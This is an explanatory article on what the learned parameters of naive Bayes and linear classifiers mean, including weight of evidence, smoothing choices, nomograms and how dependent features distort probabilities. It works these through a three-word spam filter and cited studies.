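# What the learned parameters of naive Bayes and linear classifiers represent, and how interpretable they are

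## What do naive Bayes and linear classifiers store after training?

A classifier is a procedure that sorts items into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Naive Bayes and linear classifiers are among the oldest kinds still in use. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces naive Bayes to 1961, when M. E. Maron used it to assign documents to subjects. Statisticians were applying logistic regression, the best-known linear classifier, to yes-or-no data in the same decade. Once trained, a classifier of either kind is a short list of numbers, usually one or two for each property it checks. Anyone can print and read the list, but that may not be enough to understand the classifier or the thing it classifies.

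### Features, categories and the score

The category is the group of things the classifier should pick out, such as spam. A feature is one measured property of an item, such as whether a message contains the word "free". A word feature usually has the value 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Features can also measure things other than words, as in SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that Jurafsky and Martin use as an example, which checks whether the subject line is all in capitals.

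Training computes the classifier's parameters, the numbers it uses to classify, from a training set of items that people have already labelled with the right category. After training, the classifier can use these parameters to classify a new item without the training set.

A linear classifier has one parameter for each feature, called a weight, and one constant, b. To classify an item, it multiplies each feature value by its weight and adds everything up:

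score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the feature values and w₁ to wₙ the weights. A feature with a positive weight raises the score for the category, and one with a negative weight lowers it. In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) score a film review that has three words from a list of positive words, with a weight of 2.5 each, and two from a list of negative words, with a weight of −5 each. Those two features add up to −2.5, and four more features and the constant bring the total to 0.833.

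In logistic regression and naive Bayes, the score is the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the category to the probability of its alternative. A log odds of 0 means the two are equally likely. The review's score of 0.833 corresponds to odds of about 2.3 to 1, or a probability of 0.70 that the review is favourable. Scores from other linear classifiers can't be read as log odds, and only their sign matters.

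The decision boundary is the set of inputs that fall exactly on the cut-off between two classes. If the cut-off is a probability of 50%, these inputs have a score of 0. They form a straight line with two features, a flat plane with three, and a hyperplane with more, which is why the classifier is called "linear". Users can move the cut-off. For example, someone worried about losing real messages might want a spam filter to act only when the estimated probability of spam is very high.

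### A spam filter with three words

Suppose the training set holds 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, and the filter checks for three words.

| Word | Spam messages containing it | Legitimate messages containing it |
|---|---|---|
| "free" | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| "meeting" | 5 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| "attached" | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Training naive Bayes means making this table. The classifier stores the share of spam in the training set (here a half) and the two proportions in each word's row. People usually add a small amount to every count, because otherwise any message containing a word that never occurred in the training spam would get a spam probability of zero.

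Now a message arrives that contains "free" but not "meeting". Before looking at any words, the odds of spam are 100 to 100, or 1 to 1. Each word then contributes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a feature value occurs inside the category than outside it. "Free" occurs in 60% of the spam and 10% of the legitimate mail, so its ratio is 6. "Meeting" is missing from 95% of the spam and 60% of the legitimate mail, so its absence has a ratio of 95/60, about 1.58. Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds, combines them by multiplication:

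1 × 6 × (95/60) = 9.5

The odds that the message is spam are 9.5 to 1, a probability of 9.5/10.5, or about 0.905. The word "attached" is equally common in spam and non-spam messages, so its ratio is 1 whether or not it occurs, and it doesn't change the odds.

The multiplication assumes that features are conditionally independent, meaning that within a category, one feature carries no information about another. This assumption is why the method is called "naive". The table doesn't show how many messages contain "free" but not "meeting", so naive Bayes estimates these counts by taking 60% of 95% of the spam, which is 57 messages, and 10% of 60% of the legitimate mail, which is 6. The resulting ratio is 9.5 to 1. Given the table, the actual counts could be anywhere from 55 to 60 for spam and from 0 to 10 for legitimate mail.

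Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so with present-or-absent features like these naive Bayes is itself a linear classifier.

Real filters of this kind were larger but worked the same way. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues trained one on 1,538 messages. They began with all the words in the mail, added about 35 hand-picked phrases and 20 other clues, such as the type of the sender's internet domain, and kept the 500 most informative features. The filter marked a message as junk only if the computed probability exceeded 99.9%. On 251 later messages, it caught 98.3% of the junk and marked no legitimate mail as junk. The team did not think the probabilities were accurate, and blamed the independence assumption, but kept the threshold because it worked.

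### Counting and fitting

The spam filter above builds a separate description of each kind of mail and then compares the descriptions. This is generative training, which estimates how each category produces its features. Discriminative training instead fits the weights directly to separate the categories.

In *Logistic Regression*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) illustrate the difference between generative and discriminative models with pictures of dogs and cats. A generative model has to capture what dogs and cats look like. If all the dogs in the training pictures wear collars and none of the cats do, a discriminative model can tell them apart by collars alone, and its parameters may then contain very little information about dogs.

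Logistic regression learns its weights from the same 200 messages by repeated correction, starting with every weight at zero. If the first message is spam and contains "free" but not "meeting" or "attached", the model predicts a spam probability of 0.5. The correct value is 1, so the error is 0.5. The training algorithm raises the constant and the weight on "free" by a small fraction of the error, say a tenth, which brings each to 0.05. It leaves the other two weights at zero because those words are absent. It then moves to the next message and keeps cycling through the set until the corrections become negligible. The table of counts is not enough for fitting, which depends on the words that occur together and so needs the messages themselves or a count of each word combination in each class.

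Several standard methods end in the same formula, b plus a weighted sum:

- The perceptron goes through the training examples one by one and changes its weights only when it gets one wrong.
- Logistic regression picks the weights that make the correct training labels as probable as possible.
- Linear discriminant analysis, which is generative in spite of its name, estimates an average for each category and a spread that both categories share, and calculates the weights from those.
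- The linear support vector machine picks the boundary with the widest margin between the categories, with a penalty for examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side, and only these and the examples on its edge (the support vectors) fix the result.

The shared spread in linear discriminant analysis keeps the boundary linear. Naive Bayes needs a similar restriction when its features are continuous measurements with bell-shaped distributions. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) points out that the boundary is linear only if each feature has the same variance in both categories.

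In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) found that logistic regression has lower error than naive Bayes when data are plentiful, but that naive Bayes can get close to its own, higher error limit with far fewer examples. Naive Bayes may therefore be more accurate on small training sets. Xue and Titterington ran their own simulations and experiments in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* and doubted that the amount of data determines the better classifier so reliably.

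For someone interpreting the parameters, how they were learned matters more than how accurate the classifier is, and the finished formula doesn't show how they were learned. A weight for "free" found by counting the word in two piles of mail is a different quantity from one learned by repeated correction alongside other words, and the two can have different values on the same data. This is true even though *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier* (Azeraf, 2020) shows that naive Bayes can meet the usual definition of a discriminative classifier, with logistic regression as a special case.

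### Three questions about one number

One might hope to learn at least three things from a parameter: what the classifier does, what its training data were like, and what the category is like in the world. These are easy to confuse. For example, one might hope to learn any of them from the 6 that belongs to "free".

The 6 describes exactly what the classifier does. Whenever "free" is present, the filter multiplies the odds by 6, and it would do so even if someone had made the number up. But different numbers can produce the same decisions. With the cut-off at even odds, the three-word filter flags a message only if it contains "free" and lacks "meeting". (The odds are 0.75 to 1 with both words, about 0.70 to 1 with neither, and about 0.06 to 1 with "meeting" alone.) If 70 of the spam messages had contained "free" instead of 60, the ratio would be 7 and the filter would flag the same mail.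 Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give an example with three pregnancy tests and a cut-off of 0.9. The prior probability of pregnancy in their model is 0.87, but any value from 0.684 to just under 0.970 would produce the same decisions.

The 6 also describes the training data correctly, because naive Bayes got it by counting, and "free" was six times as common in the spam pile. A fitted weight does not record how often a feature occurs in this way. Jurafsky and Martin describe how researchers use logistic regression to test whether a feature is associated with an outcome beyond the effect of other features.

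The parameters alone cannot support claims about spam in general. Whoever assembled the training set chose to include equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages. If only one incoming message in ten is spam, the odds that the example message is spam fall from 9.5 to 1 to about 1.06 to 1, and the probability falls from 0.905 to 0.51. Spam also changes, so hand-written rules go out of date. Sahami and colleagues gave this as a reason for training filters on each user's mail.

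In *L2 Naïve Bayes Classifier*, Ridgeway (2025) trains naive Bayes on data from 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia to estimate who will reoffend within three years. The data record whether the police arrested each person again. Some people reoffend without being arrested, and some arrests are mistaken, so the parameters describe people who were rearrested, a group that only partly overlaps with those who reoffended. In a table of the method's properties, Ridgeway answers "Yes" to whether it is interpretable and "No" to whether it can uncover the "true" relationship, which are separate questions.

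### The reputation for transparency

Most of the literature treats models like naive Bayes and linear classifiers as easy to interpret. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls a linear classifier "totally understandable". *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) says that linear regression is conventionally classed as transparent and deep learning as opaque, but notes that the line between the two classes is blurred.

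This reputation affects which models people use. Banks often face restrictions on nonlinear models, according to *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026), and rules that demand explanation and documentation favour linear ones. For high-stakes clinical work that requires transparency, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends logistic regression, simple decision trees and similar models as the first choice, because people can inspect the prediction logic directly. It also warns that such models can mislead when their assumptions fail.

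*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) distinguishes three kinds of transparency: simulatability (a person can think through the whole model), decomposability (each input, parameter and calculation has its own explanation) and algorithmic transparency (for a linear model, a user can work out how it will behave in any situation). *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) accepts that linear models do well on algorithmic transparency but denies that they are more interpretable in every sense. They lose simulatability when they have very many features and decomposability when those features are heavily engineered.

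The three-word filter meets every criterion, and a patient reader could check it by hand. With the 500 features that Sahami and colleagues used, the same method stores 1,001 probabilities, two for each feature and one for the share of mail that is junk. Each is as easy to define as the 60% for "free", but nobody is going to hold them all in mind at once.

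## What does each number in a naive Bayes model mean?

The three-word filter classifies a message by multiplying likelihood ratios. Its weights appear when the multiplication becomes a sum, and the derivation starts from Bayes' theorem. For a message with features x, the theorem gives the probability of spam as

P(spam | x) = P(spam) × P(x | spam) / P(x)

P(x | spam) is the share of spam that has exactly these features, and P(x) is the share of all mail that has them. The probability that the message is legitimate has the same form and the same P(x), so dividing one by the other cancels P(x):

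odds of spam = [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] × [P(x | spam) / P(x | legitimate)]

Nothing up to this point depends on the naive assumption. If the words are conditionally independent, P(x | spam) is the product of the separate probabilities for each word, and the second bracket breaks up into one likelihood ratio per word. Taking natural logarithms (written ln) then gives a sum:

log odds of spam = ln[P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + w(free) + w(meeting) + w(attached)

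Each w is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It has one value if the word is present and another if it is absent, so a small lookup table can hold all the values, as Ridgeway suggests.

| Word | Present | Absent | Present minus absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free" | ln(60/10) = 1.79 | ln(40/90) = −0.81 | 2.60 |
| "meeting" | ln(5/40) = −2.08 | ln(95/60) = 0.46 | −2.54 |
| "attached" | ln(30/30) = 0 | ln(70/70) = 0 | 0 |

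For the message with "free" but not "meeting", the log odds are 0 + 1.79 + 0.46 + 0 = 2.25. This is the logarithm of 9.5, the odds found by multiplication.

The sum has an entry for every absent word, whereas a linear classifier with present-or-absent features adds up a constant and the weights of the words that are present. To get from one form to the other, start with a message that has none of the three words. It scores −0.81 + 0.46 + 0 = −0.35, and this is the constant. If the message does contain "free", 1.79 takes the place of −0.81, a rise of 2.60. The same subtraction for "meeting" gives −2.54, so

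score = −0.35 + 2.60 × free − 2.54 × meeting + 0 × attached

The constant is the sum of the base rate of spam, expressed as log odds, and the contribution of the absent words. Half of the training mail is spam, so the base rate's log odds are 0 and the whole −0.35 comes from the absent words. If one message in ten were spam, the constant would be −2.55 and the three weights would stay the same.

### The two weights of "free"

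People call both 1.79 and 2.60 the weight of "free". The log odds rise by 1.79 when someone who didn't know whether a message contained the word learns that it does. They are 2.60 higher for a message that contains the word than for an otherwise identical message that doesn't. These differences correspond to multiplying the odds by 6 and 13.5, respectively.

Možina, Demšar and colleagues point out in *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier* that the term "odds ratio" has the same ambiguity. They use it to mean the odds after learning a feature's value divided by the odds before. In logistic regression, it means the odds at one value of a feature divided by the odds at the other. So 2.60 is the right number for comparing this filter with a logistic regression on the same mail.

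The distinction also matters when information is missing. Suppose the filter can read only the first half of a message, which contains "free", and "meeting" might or might not occur in the rest. We can ignore "attached" because it never changes the odds. With the lookup table, the filter can skip "meeting" and use 1.79 alone, which gives odds of 6 to 1. The weighted sum has no input value for "unknown". Entering 0 for "meeting" treats the word as absent, which raises the odds to 9.5 to 1 even though the word may be in the unread half.

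### Weight of evidence

The usual name for the 1.79 is weight of evidence, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Alan Turing used it for codebreaking in 1941, when I. J. Good was his main statistical assistant, and Good later popularised it. Turing measured it in bans, which use logarithms to base 10. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, explains that the name "ban" came from Banbury, the town where printers produced the codebreakers' score sheets. The presence of "free" has a weight of 0.78 bans, or 7.8 decibans. Good thought the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive was about a deciban (a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 4) or half a deciban.

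In *Weight of Evidence*, Good derives the formula from a few requirements. The weight of a piece of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. For example, a juror's earlier suspicion of the accused shouldn't change the weight of a fingerprint. The weight and the initial probability should together determine the final probability. Only functions of the likelihood ratio satisfy both requirements, and the function must be a logarithm if the weights of successive pieces of evidence are to be added together. Adding the weight to the initial log odds gives the final log odds.

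The spam filter's 1.79 therefore depends on how often each kind of mail contains "free", not on how much of each kind there is. If the training set is half spam and the inbox is one-tenth spam, the number is still correct as long as each kind of mail contains the word as often as before.

Turing also noticed that the average likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. For legitimate mail, the false hypothesis is that it is spam. A tenth of it contains "free" and gets a ratio of 6, and the rest gets a ratio of 40/90:

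0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (40/90) = 1

If the presence of a word raises the odds of spam, its absence must lower them, and vice versa. The rarer of the two usually has the larger weight in absolute value. In Ridgeway's parole data, being a woman has a weight of −0.49 as evidence of rearrest, and being a man has a weight of only 0.07. About seven in eight of the parolees are men, so learning that someone is a man adds little. The linear weight is the difference between the two, 0.56, so it doesn't show this asymmetry.

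### What the ratio leaves out

Suppose "free" occurred in 0.6% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, instead of 60% and 10%. The likelihood ratio would still be 6, but the word would no longer be typical of spam, and its presence would help with only about one spam message in 170. Its absence would have a weight of −0.005 instead of −0.81. The stored probabilities show these differences, but the ratio alone does not.

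The linear weight is also ambiguous because words with different probabilities can have the same weight. A word found in 12% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail has a likelihood ratio of 12 when present, twice that of "free". Its linear weight is still 2.60, the same as for "free", because its absence is much weaker evidence. The two words would contribute different amounts to the constant, but the constant is a single total for all the words and the base rate. When the filter uses several words, nobody can work out the probabilities from that total.

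Even the probabilities don't show how much data they come from. Možina and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of a weight of evidence, but it requires the counts. If "free" appears in 60 of 100 spam messages and 10 of 100 legitimate ones, the 95% confidence interval for its weight runs from about 1.2 to 2.4, which means a ratio between 3.3 and 11. If it appears in 6 of 1,000 spam messages and 1 of 1,000 legitimate ones, the estimated ratio is the same, but the interval runs from −0.3 to 3.9, so the word might not be evidence for spam at all.

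The ratio of the two probabilities is enough for some purposes. Good argues that in legal cases the ratio must be easier to judge than the probabilities themselves, because any exact body of evidence is extremely improbable whether or not the accused is guilty.

### Checking a number against a count

Anyone with the training mail can check the 60% for "free" by repeating the count, which takes one pass through the data. As new mail arrives, the filter can update its probabilities by adding to the totals.

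Counting can also reveal errors that don't affect the classifier's decisions. In Chan and Darwiche's pregnancy example, the urine test misses 27% of pregnancies and gives a false positive for 10.7% of women who aren't pregnant. Changing these figures to 10% and 5% would not alter any decision, so one could not detect the change by trying every combination of test results, but could by counting the results of women known to be pregnant.

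Each count involves only one word, so adding a word to the filter doesn't change the numbers for the others. Suppose the filter also starts checking for "invoice", which occurs in 20 of the spam messages and 25 of the legitimate ones. The entries for "free", "meeting" and "attached" stay the same. In the weighted sum, the only old number that changes is the constant, which goes from −0.35 to −0.29 to account for messages without "invoice". Jointly fitted weights, such as those of logistic regression, generally do change when a feature is added. But because naive Bayes counts each word separately, it will count much the same evidence twice if a new word nearly always appears together with "free".

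### Smoothing

Suppose "lottery" occurs in 8 of the 100 spam messages and in none of the legitimate ones. The likelihood ratio is then 8% divided by zero, and the weight is infinite. Adjusting the counts to prevent this is called smoothing.

A common method is the Laplace correction, which adds 1 to each count and adds the number of possible feature values to each total. That number is 2 for a word that is either present or absent. The proportions for "lottery" become 9/102 and 1/102, so the ratio is 9 and the weight is 2.20.

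Adding 1 is only a convention, though. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, add 1 divided by the number of training examples. With 200 messages this is 0.005, which would give "lottery" a ratio of 8.005/0.005 = 1,601 and a weight of 7.38. Zelič, Kononenko and colleagues, in *Induction of decision trees and Bayesian classification*, use the "m-estimate", which moves the probability of a category, given the feature, towards the category's base rate. The user picks the number m, and a larger m moves the probability further. The usual choice of m = 2 happens to give "lottery" the same ratio as adding 1, which is 9, but m = 20 would give it a ratio of 1.8 and a weight of 0.59.

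So the same counts, 8 and 0, can produce weights of 0.59, 2.20 or 7.38, and the weight of "lottery" is largely the modeller's choice. That choice matters much less for "free", whose weight the Laplace correction changes only from 1.79 to 1.71. If a few very large weights top a list, it is worth checking whether they come from counts near zero.

### Repeated words and continuous measurements

The filter so far uses the Bernoulli version of naive Bayes, which records only whether each word is present or absent. The multinomial version, which is common for text, counts every occurrence. Its parameter for "free" is the share of all words in the spam that are "free". Suppose "free" makes up 90 of the 10,000 words in the spam and 30 of the 20,000 in the legitimate mail. The shares are 0.9% and 0.15%, so the ratio is again 6. But a message that contains "free" three times now gets 3 × 1.79, and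 a message without it gets nothing for that word. Each word therefore has only one weight, which removes the ambiguity between 1.79 and 2.60.

However, adding a word now shifts the weights of all the old words by the same amount. The shares in each category have to add up to 100%, and a new word changes the totals they are calculated from.

The Gaussian version handles continuous measurements by storing an average and a variance for each category and assuming that values within a category follow a bell curve. Suppose capitals make up 20% of the letters in an average spam message and 10% in an average legitimate one, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in both. The weight per percentage point is the difference between the averages divided by the variance, (20 − 10)/10² = 0.1. The evidence is neutral at 15%, halfway between the averages, so a message with 25% capitals adds 0.1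 × (25 − 15) = 1 to the log-odds of spam.

If the standard deviation for spam is 20 points instead, no single weight can describe the effect of capitals. A message with 40% capitals scores 3.3, one with 10% scores −0.82, and one with none scores −0.69. The model rates the message with no capitals as slightly more likely to be spam than the one with 10% because the spam curve is wider, which makes it higher relative to the other curve at both extremes. This result comes from the assumed shape of the curves, and the actual mail may not show the same pattern.

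Modellers can divide the measurement into bands and count the items in each instead of using a bell curve. Domingos and Pazzani compared the two approaches on 28 data sets. Bands were more accurate on 12 and less accurate on 7, and their average accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 77.8% for the bell curve. Bands are also easier to check, since each has its own count. The weights for Ridgeway's age bands fall steadily from 0.63 for parolees aged 18–22 at release to −0.64 for those aged 48 or older, although the method didn't require this.

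Someone still has to choose the bands, and the choice can matter a lot. Zelič and colleagues used naive Bayes to classify sports injuries and got 59.4% of cases right with sharp-edged bands and 69.4% after blurring the edges. They concluded that the sharp edges had exaggerated the importance of the continuous measurements, which their medical expert didn't consider very important.

### Weights are relative to an alternative

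The ratio of 6 for "free" compares spam with one particular collection of legitimate mail. Suppose that collection contains 20 newsletters, 8 of which use "free", and 80 personal messages, 2 of which do. In total, 10 legitimate messages use it, as in the original table. If we compare spam with only the newsletters, the ratio is 60%/40% = 1.5, a weight of 0.41. If we compare it with only the personal messages, the ratio is 60%/2.5% = 24, a weight of 3.18.

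The weight of 1.79 depends on the proportions of the two kinds of legitimate mail as well as on the spam. If half of the legitimate mail were newsletters, "free" would occur in about 21% of it and the weight would drop to 1.04, even though the spam hadn't changed.

With more than two categories, naive Bayes calculates a score for each and picks the highest. The word "free" then has a stored probability for each category, but a weight of evidence only for a chosen pair, such as spam against newsletters. The log odds of spam against all other categories combined are generally not a sum of separate weights for each word, because words that are independent within newsletters and within personal messages are usually not independent in a mixture of the two.

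In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Daumé and colleagues think explanations should make the comparison explicit, because people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. When there are many categories, they suggest ruling out groups of them in stages. A medical system might first explain why a disease is viral and not bacterial, then compare families of viruses, and finally compare the predicted disease with similar ones. They also want explanations to show the base rate separately from the evidence, since people are bad at combining the two, but the constant of −0.35 in the weighted sum does not separate them.

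### Balance sheets, doctors and nomograms

Weights of evidence add up, so a prediction can be shown as an itemized sum. Ridgeway does this for a woman on parole, with the weights multiplied by 100. The base rate contributes 31, a property offence 28, and one to two years in prison 11. Some college education contributes −52, being a woman −49, being 38 to 42 years old −19, and having no earlier violent convictions −7. The total is −57, which corresponds to a probability of 0.36 that the police will arrest her again within three years. Ridgeway, Madigan and colleagues present a decision about knee surgery in the same way in *Interpretable Boosted Naive Bayes Classification*. A knee that locks contributes 172 to a total of 195, which corresponds to an 88% probability of surgery.

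The computer scientist Igor Kononenko showed similar tables to doctors in Ljubljana. His paper *Semi-Naive Bayesian Classifier* reports that the doctors preferred the tables to the if-then rules of a decision tree and found them closer to how they diagnose patients themselves. His later survey, *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis*, reports that doctors rated the stored table of probabilities "good" and the explanations of individual decisions "very good". The doctor who assessed the sports injury system also liked the sums, and complained that the decision trees ignored important information about the patient.

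This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. It comes from the systems' developer talking with a few specialists; Kononenko thanks three by name for their help, which included judging the explanations. The doctors said what they liked, but user studies would be needed to test whether such tables help people predict or correct a classifier.

The numbers in the doctors' tables also differ from Good's weights of evidence. They are Kononenko's "information gain", the logarithm of the probability of a diagnosis given a feature, divided by its probability beforehand. Information gain depends on the base rate. In the spam filter, "free" raises the probability of spam from 0.5 to 0.86, a gain of 0.8 bits (logarithms to base 2). If only a tenth of the mail were spam, the word would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, a gain of 2 bits. The weight of evidence is 2.6 bits in both cases. For this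 kind of reason, Good had objected to using the ratio of the two probabilities as a measure of support.

Kononenko called the knowledge in a naive Bayes model "implicit", because a doctor can't classify a patient directly from a table of probabilities but can follow a decision tree without a computer. A nomogram, a diagram for doing calculations with a ruler, removes this difficulty. Demšar, Zupan and colleagues proposed one for naive Bayes in *Naive Bayesian-based nomogram for prediction of prostate cancer recurrence* (1999), and Možina and colleagues developed the idea further in 2004.

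Their main example predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Each feature has a horizontal line, on which each value is marked according to its weight of evidence. The user reads off the points for each known value, adds them up, and finds the probability on a scale at the bottom. Zero points means no change from the overall survival rate of 32.3%. Being a woman is worth 100 points, the most of any value, and being a man is worth about −30. Being a child is worth just under 50 points, which raises the probability of survival to about 52%. Travelling first class adds about 70 more and raises it to about 80%.

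A nomogram of the spam filter would show both weights of "free" on one line, with "present" marked at 1.79 and "absent" at −0.81. The line between them would be 2.60 long. Možina and colleagues also draw a version in which every line starts at zero on the left, as is usual for logistic regression. This makes naive Bayes easier to compare with logistic regression, but it hides which values are evidence for the category and which are against it.

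Each nomogram shows one category against all the others, so a problem with 30 diagnoses would need up to 30 nomograms. They also get crowded when a model has many features. The *Nomogram* tool in Orange, a free data-mining program, still draws them for naive Bayes and logistic regression, but it shows only the highest-ranked features when they don't all fit.

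## What happens to those numbers when features depend on one another?

Suppose the spam filter also starts checking for the word "offer", and that "offer" occurs in exactly the messages that contain "free". Counting gives it the same numbers as "free": 60% of spam, 10% of legitimate mail, and a likelihood ratio of 6. The example message contains "free" but not "meeting", so it must also contain "offer", and its odds of being spam become

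1 × 6 × 6 × (95/60) = 57

The probability rises from 0.905 to about 0.983, although we have learned nothing new about the message. Naive Bayes double counts the evidence because it multiplies the ratios as if the words were conditionally independent. The product is therefore wrong, even though each stored number still accurately describes the training mail.

Double counting can also change decisions. A message with both "free" and "meeting" used to have odds of 0.75 to 1, so the filter let it through. It now has odds of 4.5 to 1, so the filter flags it.

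*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a report on a model for estimating whether AI systems are conscious, illustrates the mistake with an example from Wittgenstein. A man doubts a story in his newspaper, so he checks it against a second copy of the same paper, which gives him no new evidence. A different paper that relied on the same wire report would give him a bit more, but still less than an independent report would. Most related words are like those two different papers, in that the evidence they provide overlaps but isn't identical.

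### How large is the error?

The correct ratio for a pair of words is the share of spam containing both divided by the share of legitimate mail containing both. Naive Bayes estimates each share by multiplying the separate percentages for the two words. For "free" and "offer", this gives 36% of spam (60% × 60%), when the real figure is 60%, and 1% of legitimate mail (10% × 10%), when the real figure is 10%. Both estimates are too low, but the one for legitimate mail is off by a larger factor, so the ratio comes out at 36 instead of 6.

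*When is the Naive Bayes approximation not so naive?* (Stephens, Flores Huerta and Ruíz Linares, 2017) writes this error as a difference between two logarithms, one for each category. Here it is ln(60/36) − ln(10/1) = 0.51 − 2.30 = −1.79. The correct log odds are lower than the filter's by 1.79, exactly the weight of one extra "free".

Because the error is a difference, it can be zero even when the words are strongly dependent, and it can also have the opposite sign. Every row in this table has the same stored numbers for each word, 60% and 10%.

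| How the two words are related | Spam with both | Legitimate mail with both | True ratio | Naive Bayes ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in both categories | 36% | 1% | 36 | 36 |
| Exact copies | 60% | 10% | 6 | 36 |
| Dependent in both, errors cancel | 54% | 1.5% | 36 | 36 |
| Dependent only in spam | 51% | 1% | 51 | 36 |

The last row could come from a shared cause. *ANCHOR* (2026) gives a formula for how much dependence a hidden cause creates between two features. Suppose 625 of 1,000 spam messages belong to one advertising campaign. Each word occurs in 90% of the campaign's messages and 10% of the other spam, independently within each group. Each word then occurs in 60% of all spam, and both occur in 51% of it, compared with 36% if they were independent. If the words are independent in legitimate mail, finding both is stronger evidence of spam than naive Bayes calculates.

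Errors that cancel in one kind of message may not cancel in another. In the third row, "free" occurs without "offer" in 6% of spam and 8.5% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 0.71. Naive Bayes gives 6 × (40/90) = 2.67, so it counts this combination as evidence for spam when it is weak evidence against it. Stephens and colleagues point out that the errors within a category can't all have the same sign, because the probabilities of all the combinations must sum to 1. If naive Bayes underestimates how often two words occur together, it must overestimate the probability of some other combination.

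### Right decisions from wrong probabilities

The duplicate word lowers the filter's accuracy only slightly. If "free" and "meeting" are independent within each category, 3 of the 100 spam messages and 4 of the 100 legitimate ones contain both. The filter now flags these 7 messages, so it catches 3 more spam messages but blocks 4 more legitimate ones. It classifies 150 of the 200 messages correctly, down from 151.

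Domingos and Pazzani explain why the damage is often small. In their example there are two categories of equal size and three features, A, B and C. B is an exact copy of A, and C is independent of A. Let p be the probability of the category given A alone, and q its probability given C alone. Since B adds nothing, the best rule accepts an item if pq > (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to

q > 1 − p

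Naive Bayes counts A twice, so it accepts an item if p²q > (1 − p)²(1 − q), or

q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

On a graph of q against p, the correct rule's boundary is a straight diagonal, and the naive Bayes boundary is a curve that meets it at both ends and crosses it in the middle. The two rules disagree only about items between these lines, in two narrow regions that cover just under 10% of the graph. The message with "free" and "meeting" is in one of them. Its p is 6/7 (0.857) and its q is 5/45 (0.111), which is above the 0.027 that naive Bayes requires at that p but below the 0.143 that the correct rule requires.

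More generally, naive Bayes makes the best possible decision about an item whenever its estimate is on the same side of 50% as the true probability. Domingos and Pazzani give the example of a true probability of 0.51 and an estimate of 0.99. The estimate is badly wrong but leads to the same decision as the true probability.

Naive Bayes can make optimal decisions even when its features are completely dependent. *An Analysis of Naive Bayes Classifier on Low-Entropy Distributions* (Rish, Hellerstein and Thathachar, 2001) proves that it does so if the categories are equally common and every feature is a one-to-one function of every other. If the filter checked only for "free" and nine exact copies of it, the odds would be 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, instead of 6. That is far too high, but the decision would be the same because both numbers are above 1.

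The condition about equal categories matters because duplicating a word counts its evidence twice but the base rate only once. If only a tenth of the mail were spam, a message with "free" would have odds of (1/9) × 6 = 0.67, and the filter should let it through. With one duplicate, the odds would be (1/9) × 6 × 6 = 4, and the filter would flag it. Rish and colleagues also simulated 500 problems with two features and varying amounts of dependence. Naive Bayes did best when the features were independent or nearly exact copies, and worst when the dependence was between those extremes.

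These results show that wrong probabilities can lead to right decisions, but they don't explain why this happens so often. Domingos and Pazzani calculate that naive Bayes is optimal in half of the space of possible true and estimated probabilities, but a random estimate would also fall on the correct side of 50% half the time. Stephens and colleagues, following earlier work by Zhang, similarly object that the argument doesn't rule out inaccurate estimates falling on the wrong side of 50%. They think cancellation between categories and between groups of features explains much of why the decisions are so often right.

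### Does dependence predict mistakes?

Naive Bayes can do well even when features depend on one another. Domingos and Pazzani compared it with three more flexible methods on 28 data sets. It was more accurate than C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 19 of them and less accurate on 9. They also measured the dependence between each pair of features within the categories. The average dependence in a data set had almost no relation to how well naive Bayes did against C4.5 (R² = 0.04, meaning that dependence accounts for about 4% of the variation). R² was even lower for the other two methods.

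Two of the data sets show that dependence between features can be a poor guide to how accurate naive Bayes will be. In the labour negotiations data, every feature depended noticeably on at least one other, and the average dependence was 0.474, among the highest in the study. Yet naive Bayes got 91.3% right, while C4.5 got 78.1%. In the chess endgames data, the average dependence was only 0.015, but naive Bayes got 88.0% right and C4.5 got 99.2%.

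Average dependence can be low even when a few pairs of features matter a great deal, and averaging over the categories hides whether errors cancel. In *Error-Dependency Relationships for the Naïve Bayes Classifier with Binary Features*, Kuncheva and Hoare compared several measures on 23 data sets. Average dependence had a correlation of only 0.06 with the accuracy of naive Bayes, while a measure of how much the dependence differs between categories had a correlation of 0.72.

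This second result is puzzling because accuracy was higher when the dependence differed more between the categories, whereas simulations with only two features had shown naive Bayes to be nearly optimal when the dependence was similar in both. One possible reason is that Kuncheva and Hoare measured accuracy rather than the shortfall from the best possible classifier, and categories with very different patterns of dependence may be easier to tell apart.

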